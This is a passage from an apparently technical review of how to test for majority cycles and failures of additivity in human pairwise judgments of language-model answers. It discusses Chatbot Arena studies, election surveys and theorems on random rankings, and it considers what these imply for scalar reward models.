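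A test for cycles compares the observed data with what a population without cycles would produce. Counting circular triads is the simplest test, but it performed poorly in a simulation by Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*. They simulated 30 items with ten comparisons per pair and added a cyclic component to two triangles. Kendall and Babington Smith's count of circular triads detected it in 7.8% of trials, barely more than the 5% expected by chance. A test based on the squared gaps between the observed averages and those predicted by the best-fitting scores detected it in 81.8%. The simulated comparisons were graded, like the difference between two ratings, so the exact figures don't carry over to simple choices of one item over another.

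For plain choices, Xing uses a *parametric bootstrap*, which means simulating many datasets from a fitted model:

1. Fit the Bradley-Terry model to the votes and calculate the cyclic component's share of the squared log-odds.
2. For each pair, draw as many simulated votes as the real dataset contains, using the fitted win rate.
3. Calculate the cyclic share of the simulated dataset.
4. Repeat the last two steps 2,000 times and find how often the simulated share is at least as large as the real one.

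Xing's simulations for Chatbot Arena show why an observed cyclic share needs to be compared with chance. The fitted model had no cyclic component, but the simulated votes still had an average cyclic share of 2.5%, and the share exceeded 3.5% in 5% of the simulations. The real votes had a cyclic share above 3.5%.

A *likelihood-ratio test* instead compares how probable the votes are under the Bradley-Terry model and under a model that gives every pair its own win rate. Twice the difference in log-likelihood follows a chi-squared distribution if every pair has plenty of votes. Its degrees of freedom are the number of pairs minus the number of items plus one. For the 20 raters, the statistic is 3.36 with one degree of freedom, just short of the 3.84 required at the 5% level. When many pairs have few votes, the chi-squared distribution is a poor approximation, and the analyst should find the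 threshold by simulation, as Xing also did.

Both tests have the Bradley-Terry model as their null hypothesis, so rejecting it shows that additivity fails, not that a majority cycle exists. The model may be rejected because choices depend on scores through a curve other than the Bradley-Terry one.

Chawla and colleagues avoid this problem with a *non-parametric* null hypothesis, one that assumes no particular curve. They estimate how the win rate depends on the gap between two items' average win rates, requiring only that it never falls as the gap grows and that it equals 50% when there is no gap. They then simulate 1,000 datasets from this relationship and compare their strong-stochastic-transitivity deficits with the observed one. The reported tests used AI models' choices.

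Their test still substitutes average win rates for the unknown scores, which works best when the scores are close together. It also needs each item to have faced similar opponents, because an answer compared only with weak ones will have a high average whatever its quality. Three answers give the test little information, and for the 20 raters the deficit is already zero.

Rejecting this broader null hypothesis doesn't establish a majority cycle. An analyst who wants to know whether any ranking fits the majorities needs to test weak stochastic transitivity itself, as Toyoda does. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* replaces separate tests with a model that estimates the probability that each level of transitivity holds. In a simple Bayesian example, if every win rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely beforehand and the three pairs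 are independent, the probability of a majority cycle is 25% before any votes and 52% after the 20 raters' votes.

All these calculations treat votes as independent, which is often false. If one person supplies 50 votes on the same pair of models, the tests treat them as 50 people's opinions and find too many cycles. Assuming independence can also make the evidence look too weak. If the 20 raters' 60 votes are treated as independent, the loop sum of 1.45 has a standard error of about 0.81, so it is only 1.8 standard errors from zero. But each person voted on all three pairs, and a consistent rater's votes partly cancel out around the loop. Accounting for this reduces the standard error to about 0.38, which puts the loop sum 3.8 standard errors from zero. This is good evidence that additivity fails in the population, even though C's majority over A may be due to chance. An analyst can handle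 both situations by resampling whole raters, keeping each person's votes together, instead of individual votes.

### Ties, sparse pairs and searches through many triangles

Counting a tie as half a win for each side pulls every log-odds value toward zero. If the simulation replaces each tie with a coin flip, the simulated votes are also noisier than the real ones. Both effects can hide a cyclic component. When Xing counted ties this way, the evidence against the Bradley-Terry model weakened from p = 0.008 to p = 0.06. An analyst can reduce the problem by simulating ties as a third outcome, at the rate observed for each pair.

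Counting cycles also requires a rule for pairs whose votes split evenly. Singh and Davidov call their method for finding cycles among basketball teams "more liberal" because it counts an even record as a win for both teams. With two votes per pair and no real preference, half of all pairs would split evenly, so this rule could create many cycles.

When many comparisons are missing, the analyst can estimate the share of circular triples from the triples in which all three pairs were compared. Pokharel and colleagues show that this estimate is unbiased if every pair is equally likely to be compared, regardless of the result. A leaderboard that matches models of similar strength violates this condition. Closely matched models produce more circular triples by chance, so the estimate will be too high for the full set of triples.

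Pairs with few votes can also hide a cycle among other pairs. Singh and Davidov simulated 30 items with 10 or 20 comparisons on some pairs and an average of 2.5 on the rest. They placed the cyclic component in a triangle of well-compared pairs. A test that used all the pairs detected it in 11% of trials, while one that used only pairs with at least ten comparisons detected it in 68%. Setting such a minimum is reasonable, but it should be chosen before looking at the results, because an analyst who tries several and reports the one with the most cycles will exaggerate the evidence.

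The same problem arises when analysts search for individual cycles. The 55 text models in Tang and colleagues' collection form 26,235 possible triangles. Testing each at the 5% level would produce about 1,300 significant results even if the Bradley-Terry model were exactly right. Xing found triangles up to three standard errors from zero in the Arena votes, but considered this unremarkable given the number of triangles.

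A single test of the whole dataset avoids this problem, but it cannot show which items form a cycle. An analyst can find them by recording the largest triangle sum, in standard errors, in each simulated dataset and accepting a real triangle only if its sum exceeds 95% of those maximums. Alternatively, the analyst can search for cycles in half of the raters' votes and test only the strongest candidates on the other half.

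## How often cycles have been found in human judgments of model answers

Most of the evidence comes from Chatbot Arena. Two studies found that one score per model does not fully explain Arena votes, but both measured failures of additivity, which can occur without a majority cycle. A third study counted majority cycles among models but compared the count only with what random voting would produce. No comparable measurement seems to exist for answers to a single prompt.

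### The cyclic component in Arena votes

Xing started with 57,477 Arena votes on 64 models and dropped the 31% that were ties. He then kept only pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes, and only the largest group of models connected by those pairs. This left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs among 32 models, about 15% of the 496 pairs those models could form. The graph of these pairs has 74 − 32 + 1 = 43 independent loops in which additivity could fail.

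The cyclic component accounted for 4.2% of the squared log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5% in Xing's simulated votes (p = 0.008). A likelihood-ratio test gave almost the same result (p = 0.007). The votes therefore depart from additivity by more than chance would explain. The 4.2% is not the proportion of triangles that are cycles.

Using one score per model still loses little accuracy. The best-fitting scores lose 0.0034 bits per comparison relative to the observed win rates, where one bit is the information in a fair coin flip. Part of this loss is sampling noise, and Xing roughly estimates the rest at 0.0013 bits. Near even odds, that corresponds to a typical error of about two percentage points, such as predicting 50% when the true rate is 52%. On the cycle among the 20 raters, a scalar model loses about 0.040 bits per comparison, or 12 times the Arena loss before correcting for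 sampling noise.

An error of two percentage points can produce a majority cycle only among models of nearly equal strength. Suppose the cyclic component adds 0.085 to the log-odds of each pair in a triangle, the typical size implied by Xing's corrected estimate. The three majorities then form a cycle only if all three scores lie within 0.17 of one another, or about 30 Elo points. If the scores are exactly equal, each majority is about 52%, and an analyst would need roughly 4,400 decisive votes per pair for an 80% chance of detecting that majority, while Xing's pairs averaged 203 votes.

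No single triangle stood out, though a small average alone does not rule out a few large cycles. The triangles with the largest sums involved closely related versions, such as GPT-4 from March 2023 and a GPT-4 preview from November 2023. Xing attached no significance to this.

The result is fairly stable when the minimum number of votes per pair changes, with p = 0.046 at 50 votes and p = 0.008 at 200. Counting ties as half-wins weakens the evidence to p = 0.06, and also including sparsely compared pairs makes it insignificant. Xing attributes this to a large number of uninformative votes. That is plausible, but someone who regards a tie as a real judgment that two answers are equally good has less reason to reject the Bradley-Terry model.

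### Closely related models

*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) looks for where additivity fails in 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. Its hypothesis comes from an old idea in choice theory. When two options are nearly identical, people compare them on the few details that differ, and the better one wins more often than its overall appeal would suggest. Choices between very different options depend more on taste.

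To test this, they multiplied the score difference by a factor $k$ that depends on how two models are related:

$$\ln\frac{P(i \text{ beats } j)}{P(j \text{ beats } i)} = k_{ij}(s_i-s_j).$$

Here $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the models' scores, and $k$ is 1 for unrelated models. A larger $k$ means votes are more one-sided than the scores imply. They assigned the relationships before looking at any votes, then estimated the scores and factors together from 1.14 million decisive votes on 2,650 pairs.

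The factor was 1.37 for versions of one model, 1.26 for models of different sizes from one generation and 1.12 for other models from the same lab. For example, the larger version of Meta's Llama 3 beat the smaller one in 64.7% of their 7,797 decisive votes, while their results against shared opponents implied that it would win 60.3%.

The size of the effect depends on how the analyst treats ties.

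| Pair of models | Ties dropped | Ties as a third outcome | Ties as half-wins | 2025 votes, ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.21 | 1.19 | 1.24 |
| Sizes of one generation | 1.26 | 1.23 | 1.10 | 1.15 |
| Other models from one lab | 1.12 | 1.13 | 1.06 | 1.17 |

Every factor is above 1, but some are uncertain. The estimate for versions in the main dataset is based on only 17 pairs from 12 model families, and its 95% interval is 1.20 to 1.76. There are too few 2025 votes to establish each factor separately, although the factors together fit those votes better than the Bradley-Terry model does (p = 0.004).

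A simpler check that doesn't estimate any factors supports the main result. For each pair of models, Bakshi and colleagues compared the direct log-odds with the log-odds implied by the two models' results against shared opponents. If preferences are additive, the direct log-odds should rise with the implied ones at a slope of 1. The slope was 0.99 for unrelated models, 1.28 for different versions of a model, 1.23 for different sizes of a model, and 1.10 for other models from the same lab.

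Correcting for these failures of additivity barely changed the leaderboard. The average model moved by 2.2 Elo points and the most affected one by 8, and no pair of versions or sizes changed order. The correction matters more to a lab that wants to know how often a new version beats the old one, because ordinary scores put the odds between related models about 9% too close to even.

### Why the misfit is weak evidence of cycles

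A positive factor can change the size of a majority but cannot reverse it. In Bakshi and colleagues' model, the higher-scoring language model therefore always wins the majority, so no majority cycle can occur.

Suppose a new version of a model scores 0.4, its predecessor scores 0, and an unrelated model scores 0.2. The new version beats the unrelated model 55% of the time, and the unrelated model beats the predecessor 55% of the time. If scores were additive, the new version would beat its predecessor 60% of the time, but multiplying their score difference by 1.37 raises this to 63%. The log-odds around the loop then sum to 0.15 instead of zero, and a Hodge decomposition assigns about 2% of their sum of squares to the cyclic component. Yet the majority preferences contain no cycle, since they rank the new version first, the unrelated model second, and the predecessor third. Part of Xing's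 cyclic component could arise this way, although neither study measured how much. The two studies may also share some votes, since both used Arena data on several of the same models.

Because Bakshi and colleagues' model assumes that no majority cycles exist, its good fit can't rule them out. A better test is whether models that can represent cycles predict new votes more accurately. Bakshi and colleagues tried a general preference model, which scores pairs of language models instead of individual ones, and other flexible models. These reduced the loss per vote by at most 0.2 millinats compared with the Bradley-Terry model, whose loss was about 1,050 millinats (a millinat is a thousandth of a nat, or about 0.00144 bits). The flexible models did worse than Bradley-Terry on pairs of language models missing from the training data.

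However, the flexible models could have improved predictions only slightly. Xing's corrected misfit of 0.0013 bits equals about 0.9 millinats per decisive vote, so even capturing it perfectly would barely help. Bakshi and colleagues' correction gained 0.96 millinats on held-out votes from 2024, and 0.91 of that came from predicting ties better. The failure of the flexible models shows that cycles contribute little to Arena votes overall, but it does not rule out cycles among a few closely matched models.

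The two studies disagree about the cause of the misfit. Xing attributes it to raters' limited attention, which makes votes close to even when a difference is hard to notice. If near-copies are hard to tell apart, votes between them should then be less decisive than their scores imply, but Bakshi and colleagues found them more decisive.

Ties may account for some of the disagreement. Raters declared a tie in 44% of votes between versions of one model and 35% of votes between unrelated models. Some raters who noticed no difference may have chosen a tie, leaving the decisive votes to those who did notice one. But even when ties count as half-wins, the factor for versions is 1.19, so limited attention does not easily explain the votes between related models. It could still matter in other comparisons, such as those between answers of very different lengths. Raters were less decisive about these,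 perhaps because they are harder to compare.

### Counts of majority cycles among models

Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *Ranking Unraveled*, report that the Bradley-Terry model preserves transitivity in 77.29% of triples in Arena data. They looked for chains in which a majority prefers model $i$ to $j$ and a majority prefers $j$ to $k$, then counted how often the fitted Bradley-Terry ranking placed the three in the order $i$, $j$, $k$. The figure therefore measures how well the ranking follows the majorities, and the other 22.71% of triples are not necessarily cycles.

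The result depends heavily on the ranking method. On the same votes, Elo kept 68.24% of the chains and a method based on random walks kept 51.38%. These percentages can't be cycle rates, because the votes contained the same number of cycles each time.

A fitted ranking can break a chain even when there are no cycles. Suppose A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 90% and A beats C 60%, with equal numbers of votes on each pair. The majorities rank the models A, B, C. But B wins more comparisons in total than A because of its large margin over C, so the Bradley-Terry model ranks B above A and breaks the only chain. The 20 raters' majorities do form a cycle, and the fitted order A, C, B breaks all three of its chains, so both examples score 0% on this measure.

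In an appendix, Daynauth and colleagues count majority cycles in two datasets, Arena and SLAM. SLAM is the smaller one, and its raters compared models' answers to questions from a specific domain.

| | Arena | SLAM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 57 | 11 |
| Comparisons | 244,978 | 2,858 |
| Cycles of three models | 393 | 19 |
| Share of all possible triples | 1.3% | 11.5% |
| Cycles expected from coin flips | 7,315 | 41 |

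The Arena share is a minimum, because a triple with an uncompared pair cannot form a cycle.

Daynauth and colleagues used Kendall and Babington Smith's test and found far fewer cycles than random choices would produce. They concluded that the inconsistencies were statistically insignificant, but the test shows only that raters did not choose at random.

Chance could account for many of the 19 cycles in SLAM, where each pair of models had about 52 comparisons. With 52 decisive votes, a model that truly wins 55% of the time would win fewer than half of them about one time in five. Some Arena models took part in only 954 comparisons, or about 17 per opponent if spread evenly. The raw counts therefore neither establish nor rule out a cycle in the population of raters. A more useful test would be to simulate both datasets from a fitted Bradley-Terry model and count the cycles in each simulation.

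### Answers to a single prompt

A developer training a reward model needs to know how often cycles occur among answers to the same prompt. A limited search found no published count of majority cycles, or of prompts without a Condorcet winner, in human judgments from MultiPref, Community Alignment, MT-Bench, HelpSteer or summarization datasets, though one may exist. Community Alignment and the two-answer HelpSteer datasets cannot be used to make such a count, and MT-Bench has too few votes per question.

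Several published results look like counts of cycles in human judgments but measure something else. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) contains 1.3 million human comparisons of long answers to 300,000 questions, but it tests AI judges for transitivity, not people. Most of the comparisons come from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where people wrote the answers. The paper treats one answer as preferred to another if it was posted later but received a higher score. Because the preferred answer always has the higher score, these comparisons can't form a cycle.

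*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) measures intransitivity on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2, two common training datasets, but Llama 3 models made the judgments. Intransitivity rates measured this way describe the AI judge, even when the dataset also contains human ratings.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines pairs of similar prompts rated by the same person and counts a pair as conflicting if the scores differ by at least 15 points. The median PRISM rater had conflicting scores on more than half of these pairs. This is evidence of unstable judgments but not of cycles, because the scores for any one prompt still form a ranking.

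Liu, Long and colleagues take a mathematical approach. Under their assumptions about how preferences arise, three answers have at least some fixed probability of forming a majority cycle. They then divide a larger set of answers into separate groups of three and treat the groups as independent. If the probability for one group is at least $c$, the probability of at least one cycle among $n$ answers is at least

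$$1-(1-c)^{\lfloor n/3\rfloor}.$$

With $c = 5\%$, for example, 30 answers would contain a cycle at least 40% of the time. The bound approaches 100% as the number of answers grows, but it applies only if real preferences satisfy the assumptions. If most people agree on which answers are accurate, cycles could be much rarer.

Existing human data could probably provide a first estimate of how often cycles occur. Bakshi and colleagues reanalyzed the summary comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues released in 2020. After exclusions, they had 177,467 comparisons on 21,462 texts, mostly Reddit posts, or about eight per text. That is enough for many sets of three summaries in which every pair was compared, if the comparisons link the same summaries. Bakshi and colleagues did not count cycles, and their model cannot represent them because it gives each summary a single quality value.

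The researchers tested whether two summaries from the same model are judged more decisively, as versions of one model are in Arena. They estimated a factor of 1.17 for the full dataset but only 1.02 for the training portion, and considered the result inconclusive. It is therefore unclear whether the failure of additivity found among whole models also affects the answers that a reward model scores.

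MultiPref could support a stronger test for cycles among models. It pairs the answers of six models at random, with about 500 comparisons for each pair of models and four raters per comparison, or roughly 2,000 judgments per pair. A cycle could appear in any of the 20 possible sets of three models. Bakshi and colleagues used these data to estimate their factors but did not report how many cycles they contain. Counting cycles in MultiPref would avoid Arena's uneven choice of opponents, though it would still combine judgments from many prompts.

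### The claim that preferences are often intransitive

Researchers have described cycles as common even without a count. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents reward models trained on data curated by people and AI systems, states that human preferences are "often intransitive and context-dependent", citing a 2024 work by Duan and colleagues.

The citation appears to refer to *A Generalized Model for Multidimensional Intransitivity* by Duan, Li and colleagues, which was published at a conference in 2017 and appeared online in 2024. They report widespread intransitivity in data on social choice, elections and online games, but none of these data contain judgments of language models' answers. In the game data, "A beats B" means that A won a match, not that a person preferred A to B.

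Sparse data can also make intransitivity look more common than it is. Duan and colleagues give an example with cycles among five players, but two of the eight relationships depend on records of two wins to one. Even two equally strong players would always have a 2-to-1 or 3-to-0 record after three games. Election data don't uniformly suggest frequent cycles either, since 86% of the elections in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) had a Condorcet winner.

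*Skywork-Reward-V2* suggests plausible sources of cycles in comparison data, including disagreements between groups of raters and near ties between answers with different styles. But its supporting figures measure agreement, not cycles. Human labeling alone reached 81% agreement on objective prompts and 76% on subjective ones, while a process combining people and AI reached 93% and 84%. Agreement can rise without changing the number of cycles, and a dataset with 76% agreement may contain no cycles.

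This is only one citation, and other papers may cite better evidence. Still, readers should check whether the data cited for the claim contain human judgments of model answers and whether the cycles occurred naturally. For example, *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) tests its method on cycles that the researchers constructed from UltraFeedback by changing the criterion from one pair to the next.

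## Cycles that come from pooling raters, prompts and criteria

As the example of the 20 raters showed, adding up the votes of consistent people can create a cycle. Adding up votes across prompts or standards of quality can do the same, even when all the raters agree.

### Pooling prompts and criteria

In the earlier example of models X, Y and Z, averaging over three equally common prompts created a cycle. Suppose instead that the order depends on the task, with X > Y > Z in coding, Y > Z > X in creative writing and Z > X > Y in translation. Whether a leaderboard shows a cycle then depends on how often its visitors ask for each task.

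| Mix of prompts | X over Y | Y over Z | Z over X | Majorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% coding, 35% writing, 25% translation | 65% | 75% | 60% | Cycle |
| 55% coding, 27% writing, 18% translation | 73% | 82% | 45% | X, Y, Z |

With these rankings, the cycle exists exactly when each task makes up less than half of the prompts. If visitors' interests change, the cycle can appear or disappear even though the models and the raters' opinions stay the same.

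Pooling raters who judge by different criteria can produce a cycle on a single prompt. Suppose a user asks how to stop taking sleeping pills. Answer A is curt but gives a correct schedule and a one-line warning. Answer B is warm but gets part of the schedule wrong and has no warning. Answer C is polite but vague, and tells the user to see a doctor first. The answers rank A, B, C on accuracy; B, C, A on tone; and C, A, B on safety. If a third of the raters judge by each criterion, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with two-thirds of the votes. This can happen even if all the raters agree on how the answers rank on each criterion.

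The cycle depends on counting wins. If each rater instead scored the answers on all three criteria and the developer added the scores with fixed weights, every answer would have one total and no cycle could occur.

A stronger cycle can appear if the criterion changes from pair to pair. Suppose one group of raters compares A with B for accuracy, another compares B with C for tone, and a third compares C with A for safety. A, B and C can then each win one comparison unanimously. An average majority above two-thirds, the limit for consistent raters, is therefore a sign that the raters or the instructions differed between pairs, or that individual raters contradicted themselves.

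### How often random rankings form a cycle

The classical calculation assumes that each rater independently picks one of the possible rankings, all equally likely. Social choice theorists call this assumption *impartial culture*. Three raters can rank three answers in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways. A cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A requires one rater with each of the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, and there are six ways to assign these rankings to the raters. The opposite cycle can also occur in six ways, so the probability of a cycle is 12/216, or 1 in 18.

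The probability of a cycle rises with the number of raters, to 8.7% for 101 raters and about 8.8% for a very large group. It stays well below the 25% that independent coin flips would give, because a rater who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. As a result, any two of the choices "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A" have a correlation of −1/3.

Liu, Long and colleagues also consider the case where every way of dividing a population among the six rankings is equally likely. In their simulation, about 6% of the divisions produced a cycle.

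The impartial culture model, which assumes every ranking is equally likely, is little help in judging whether a population's preferences are cyclic. Half of all rankings put A above B, so every pair is exactly tied in the population from which the raters come. Any majority or cycle among the raters is therefore due to sampling chance.

### Why real groups usually have fewer cycles

Majority preferences are less likely to form a cycle when raters share some judgment of quality. Suppose 30% of a population rank three answers A, B, C because A is clearly the most accurate and C the least, while the other 70% rank them at random. With three raters, the probability of a cycle is 4.4%, compared with 5.6% if everyone ranked at random. With 101 raters, it falls from 8.7% to less than 0.2%, because a large group almost always reproduces the population's majority preferences, which here follow the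 ranking A, B, C.

Raters can disagree about which answer is best without producing a majority cycle. If the answers differ only in length, and each rater has an ideal length and dislikes departures from it, raters may differ over whether the short, medium or long answer is best, but none will rank the medium one last. Economists call such preferences *single-peaked*, and they rule out a majority cycle.

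If no rater ranks B last, majority preferences among A, B and C can't form a cycle. The only ranking that then places A above B is A-B-C, so a majority that prefers A to B also prefers A to C. This rules out the cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The same argument with A and C swapped rules out the opposite cycle. In the running example, every answer is ranked last by some raters, with nine of the 20 putting C last, six putting A last and five putting B last.

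Election surveys suggest that approximate agreement of this kind is enough. In *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, Barbaro and Kurella (2025) analyzed surveys from 253 national elections in 59 countries, with about 1,730 respondents per election. Respondents had rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale, and the researchers turned these ratings into rankings. Cycles ruled out a Condorcet winner in none of the 212 parliamentary elections and in one of the 41 presidential elections, Peru's in 2011. That cycle disappeared when they weighted the sample to correct for underrepresented groups of voters.

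They also looked for cycles below the winner. Of 8,099 triples of parties or candidates, five (0.06%) formed a cycle. Under impartial culture, about 700 would be expected.

Barbaro and Kurella attribute this to ideology. Respondents gave lower ratings to parties further from their own position on a left-right scale, and seldom ranked a party in the middle last. In three-party comparisons from the 2017 Dutch election, about 80% of respondents had single-peaked preferences. But in a factor analysis, describing the ratings took two dimensions in 34% of elections and three in 49%, so preferences with several dimensions don't necessarily produce cycles.

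The Dutch election also shows that narrow majorities alone don't make a cycle likely. Respondents preferred the conservative VVD to the green party GroenLinks by 376 to 368, and the centrist D66 to the VVD by 342 to 327. Reversing both results would create a cycle, because D66 also beat GroenLinks. But only about 5% of the 938 respondents ranked the parties GroenLinks, VVD, D66, the order that favors both reversals. When the researchers resampled whole respondents, the existence of a Condorcet winner was robust, although the narrow margins leave some doubt about which party it was. An analyst who resampled the three pairs separately would overestimate the risk of a cycle.

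Other studies mostly agree. Barbaro and Kurella mention two exceptions, the Danish election of 1994 and the American election of 2016, in which earlier work had found a likely cycle. They also cite Desai and Kalandrakis, who studied 196 parliamentary elections and found that most had no strict Condorcet winner. But all 196 had at least one party that no other party beat, so the lack of a strict winner does not necessarily mean there is a cycle at the top.

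Smaller groups produce more cycles. Andrew Myers, who runs an online voting service, found them in 17% of nonpolitical polls with at least ten votes, 2.1% of those with at least 100, and 1.2% of those with at least 300. Comparison datasets rarely have more than a few raters per prompt, so they resemble the smallest polls. Election results therefore suggest that cycles are rare in a whole population of raters, but not that they are rare in the votes of three or five raters. This evidence is also indirect, because answers to a prompt may not line up along a few shared dimensions as parties do.

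### What the theorem about many answers shows

Liu, Long and colleagues prove that a majority cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows, assuming that rankings follow a *Luce model*. In this model, each answer has a positive weight, and each rater builds a ranking from the top down by repeatedly picking one of the remaining answers with probability proportional to its weight. When all the weights are equal, the model reduces to impartial culture, in which every ranking is equally likely.

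The theorem covers $m \ge 3$ independent raters and $n \ge 3$ answers whose weights all lie between two positive limits, $A$ and $B$. It states that

$$P(\text{at least one cycle}) \ge 1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants that depend on the number of raters and the limits on the weights. The proof uses the separate groups of three answers described earlier. For three raters and equal weights, each group avoids a cycle with probability 17/18, so the probability of no cycle anywhere is at most $(17/18)^{\lfloor n/3\rfloor}$.

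This result concerns the existence of one cycle somewhere among the answers. The share of triples that form a cycle does not rise at all when the weights are equal:

| Answers | Triples | Minimum chance of at least one cycle | Expected share of cyclic triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| 30 | 4,060 | 44% | 5.6% |
| 100 | 161,700 | 85% | 5.6% |

A developer with 100 answers to a prompt should expect a cycle, but under these assumptions about 94% of the triples will still fit a ranking. Liu, Long and colleagues acknowledge that in practice raters usually rank only a few answers.

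Four consistent raters cannot produce a strict majority cycle among three answers. Each pair would need at least three votes in the direction of the cycle, or nine in all, and each rater can supply only two. The proof therefore uses groups of four answers. The rankings A-B-C-D, B-C-D-A, C-D-A-B and D-A-B-C form a cycle with majorities of three to one, although A ties with C and B ties with D. With equal weights, this happens in one of every 2,304 such groups. MultiPref, for example, collects four judgments per comparison. If the same four consistent people judged all three pairs, strict majorities would show no cycle of three, and an analyst would have to look at the ties.

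#### Small panels and whole populations

The theorem's reach depends on what the Luce model implies for the whole population. Liu, Long and colleagues show that the model is equivalent to giving each answer a random waiting time and ranking the answers from the shortest time to the longest. Waiting times follow an exponential distribution, with a rate equal to the answer's weight $\lambda$. For any two answers $i$ and $j$, the chance that $i$ has the shorter time is

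$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\lambda_j}.$$

Setting each score to $r_i=\ln\lambda_i$ turns this into the Bradley-Terry formula, so one score per answer fits the population's win rates exactly. The population's majorities rank the answers by weight, with ties between answers of equal weight, so they contain no cycle.

A footnote in the paper distinguishes this Luce model from *Plackett-Luce*, which extends the Bradley-Terry model to rankings. But if each weight is written as $e^{r}$, the stage-by-stage formula is the same as the one given for Plackett-Luce in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of preference learning by Raheja and Pochhi (2026).

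The cycles in the theorem thus come from the small number of raters. Suppose A, B and C have weights of 4, 2 and 1. In the population, A beats B 67% of the time, B beats C 67% and A beats C 80%. Three raters drawn from this population produce a cycle 2.5% of the time, while 101 raters do so less than 0.1% of the time. Adding answers makes cycles more likely, because when more answers share the same range of weights, many of them have nearly equal weights. A fixed panel of raters will order some of these almost at random.

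The paper's general lower bound on the probability of a cycle in one direction among three answers is $(A^2/6B^2)^m$, which applies to any number of raters from three upward except four. The bound shrinks quickly as the number of raters or the range of weights grows. With three raters and a fourfold range of weights, it is about one in 885,000, far below the true probability in the example. The theorem therefore guarantees that cycles will eventually appear as answers are added, but it doesn't show with any precision how many answers that takes. It also assumes a fixed number of raters, and what happens when raters and answers increase together is an open question.

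Liu, Long and colleagues find a similar effect for Condorcet winners. With three raters, the probability that one exists falls roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so quadrupling the number of answers $n$ roughly halves it. This is true even if one answer has a higher weight than all the others. An answer with twice the weight of each rival would win a vote of three raters against any one of them 74% of the time, but it would seldom beat all of them if there were 99. In the whole population, however, it gets 67% of the votes against each rival, so it is the Condorcet winner.

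The paper concludes from the cycle theorem that reward models cannot fully represent human preferences, since a scalar model can reproduce only majorities that contain no cycle. That conclusion holds if the developer wants to satisfy the panel's own preferences, as with a committee of five people who will use the system. More often, raters are a sample from a wider population, and under the Luce model a scalar reward model trained on enough of them would recover that population's win rates. A population can have a cycle only if people differ in ways that a single set of weights can't describe.

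### Hidden context

Datasets often omit such differences. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell use the term *hidden context* in a 2024 paper for influences on raters' choices that the data don't record. These might include a rater's expertise, the instructions for a batch or the purpose the rater had in mind. If a share $w_z$ of the judgments comes from context $z$, the dataset contains only the average,

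$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\sum_z w_z\,P_z(A \text{ beats } B).$$

The average works like a vote among contexts, with each context weighted by its number of judgments. A developer who doubles the number of judgments from one group changes the result, perhaps without knowing that the group exists.

Two contexts are enough to create a cycle. Suppose A is a detailed answer, C is a simple one and B lies between them. Experts strongly prefer detail, and beginners mildly prefer simplicity.

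| Raters | Share of judgments | A over B | B over C | C over A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 40% | 95% | 95% | 0.3% |
| Beginners | 60% | 25% | 25% | 90% |
| All | 100% | 53% | 53% | 54% |

Each group fits the Bradley-Terry model exactly and has a clear ranking, but the pooled majorities form a cycle. The experts are nearly unanimous when they compare neighboring answers, so their majority can barely grow when they compare A with C. The beginners' majority grows from 75% to 90%, which is enough to outvote the experts, but only on that pair. If the dataset doesn't record expertise, an analyst sees only the bottom row and can't tell whether the cycle comes from two groups or from one group of confused people.

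### Splitting the data to test for pooling

If the dataset includes information about the raters, prompts or criteria, the analyst can split the data by it and check whether the cycle disappears. In the example of experts and beginners, the log-odds around the loop add up to about 0.4 in the pooled data but to zero within each group. The analyst can do the same check by prompt topic, for cycles among models, or by the criterion in the instructions.

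The comparison should use the size of the cyclic component and not just its statistical significance. Splitting leaves fewer votes in each part, so a cycle may stop being significant even if the split has nothing to do with its cause. As a benchmark, an analyst can shuffle the group labels among raters 1,000 times and count how often the cyclic component shrinks as much as it did in the real split. Each part of a random split keeps a loop sum of about 0.4 on average. When the split is by topic, the analyst shuffles the topic labels among prompts instead.

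Each part of the split data must also contain all three pairs. Suppose raters judged A against B only for accuracy, B against C only for tone and C against A only for safety. Splitting by criterion then leaves one pair in each part, and the cycle disappears because a single pair cannot form one. The raters would have to judge the missing pairs under each criterion before the split could test whether pooling criteria caused the cycle.

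As in a search for individual cycles, the analyst should choose the split before seeing the results or test it on raters held out from the search. A cycle that remains after every split may still come from a difference that nobody recorded. No published study seems to have applied this test to cycles in human judgments of model answers.

### Fitting a mixture of rankings

When the relevant groups are unknown, a *mixture of Bradley-Terry models* can try to infer them. It assumes that several sets of scores lie behind the data and estimates both the scores and how often each set applies. Chawla and colleagues use a version with up to five sets, or components. To produce a choice, their model picks component $k$ with probability $\pi_k$. Component $k$ then selects item $i$ over item $j$ with probability

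$$\frac{\alpha_k}{2}+(1-\alpha_k)\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_{ik}-\theta_{jk})}},$$

where $\theta_{ik}$ is the item's score in that component and $\alpha_k$ is the chance of a coin flip instead of a real comparison.

They mainly study AI models' choices but also fit one set of human judgments, from the Moral Machine experiment. Participants chose which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice, with the people drawn from 50 descriptions. These judgments are about moral dilemmas, not language models' answers.

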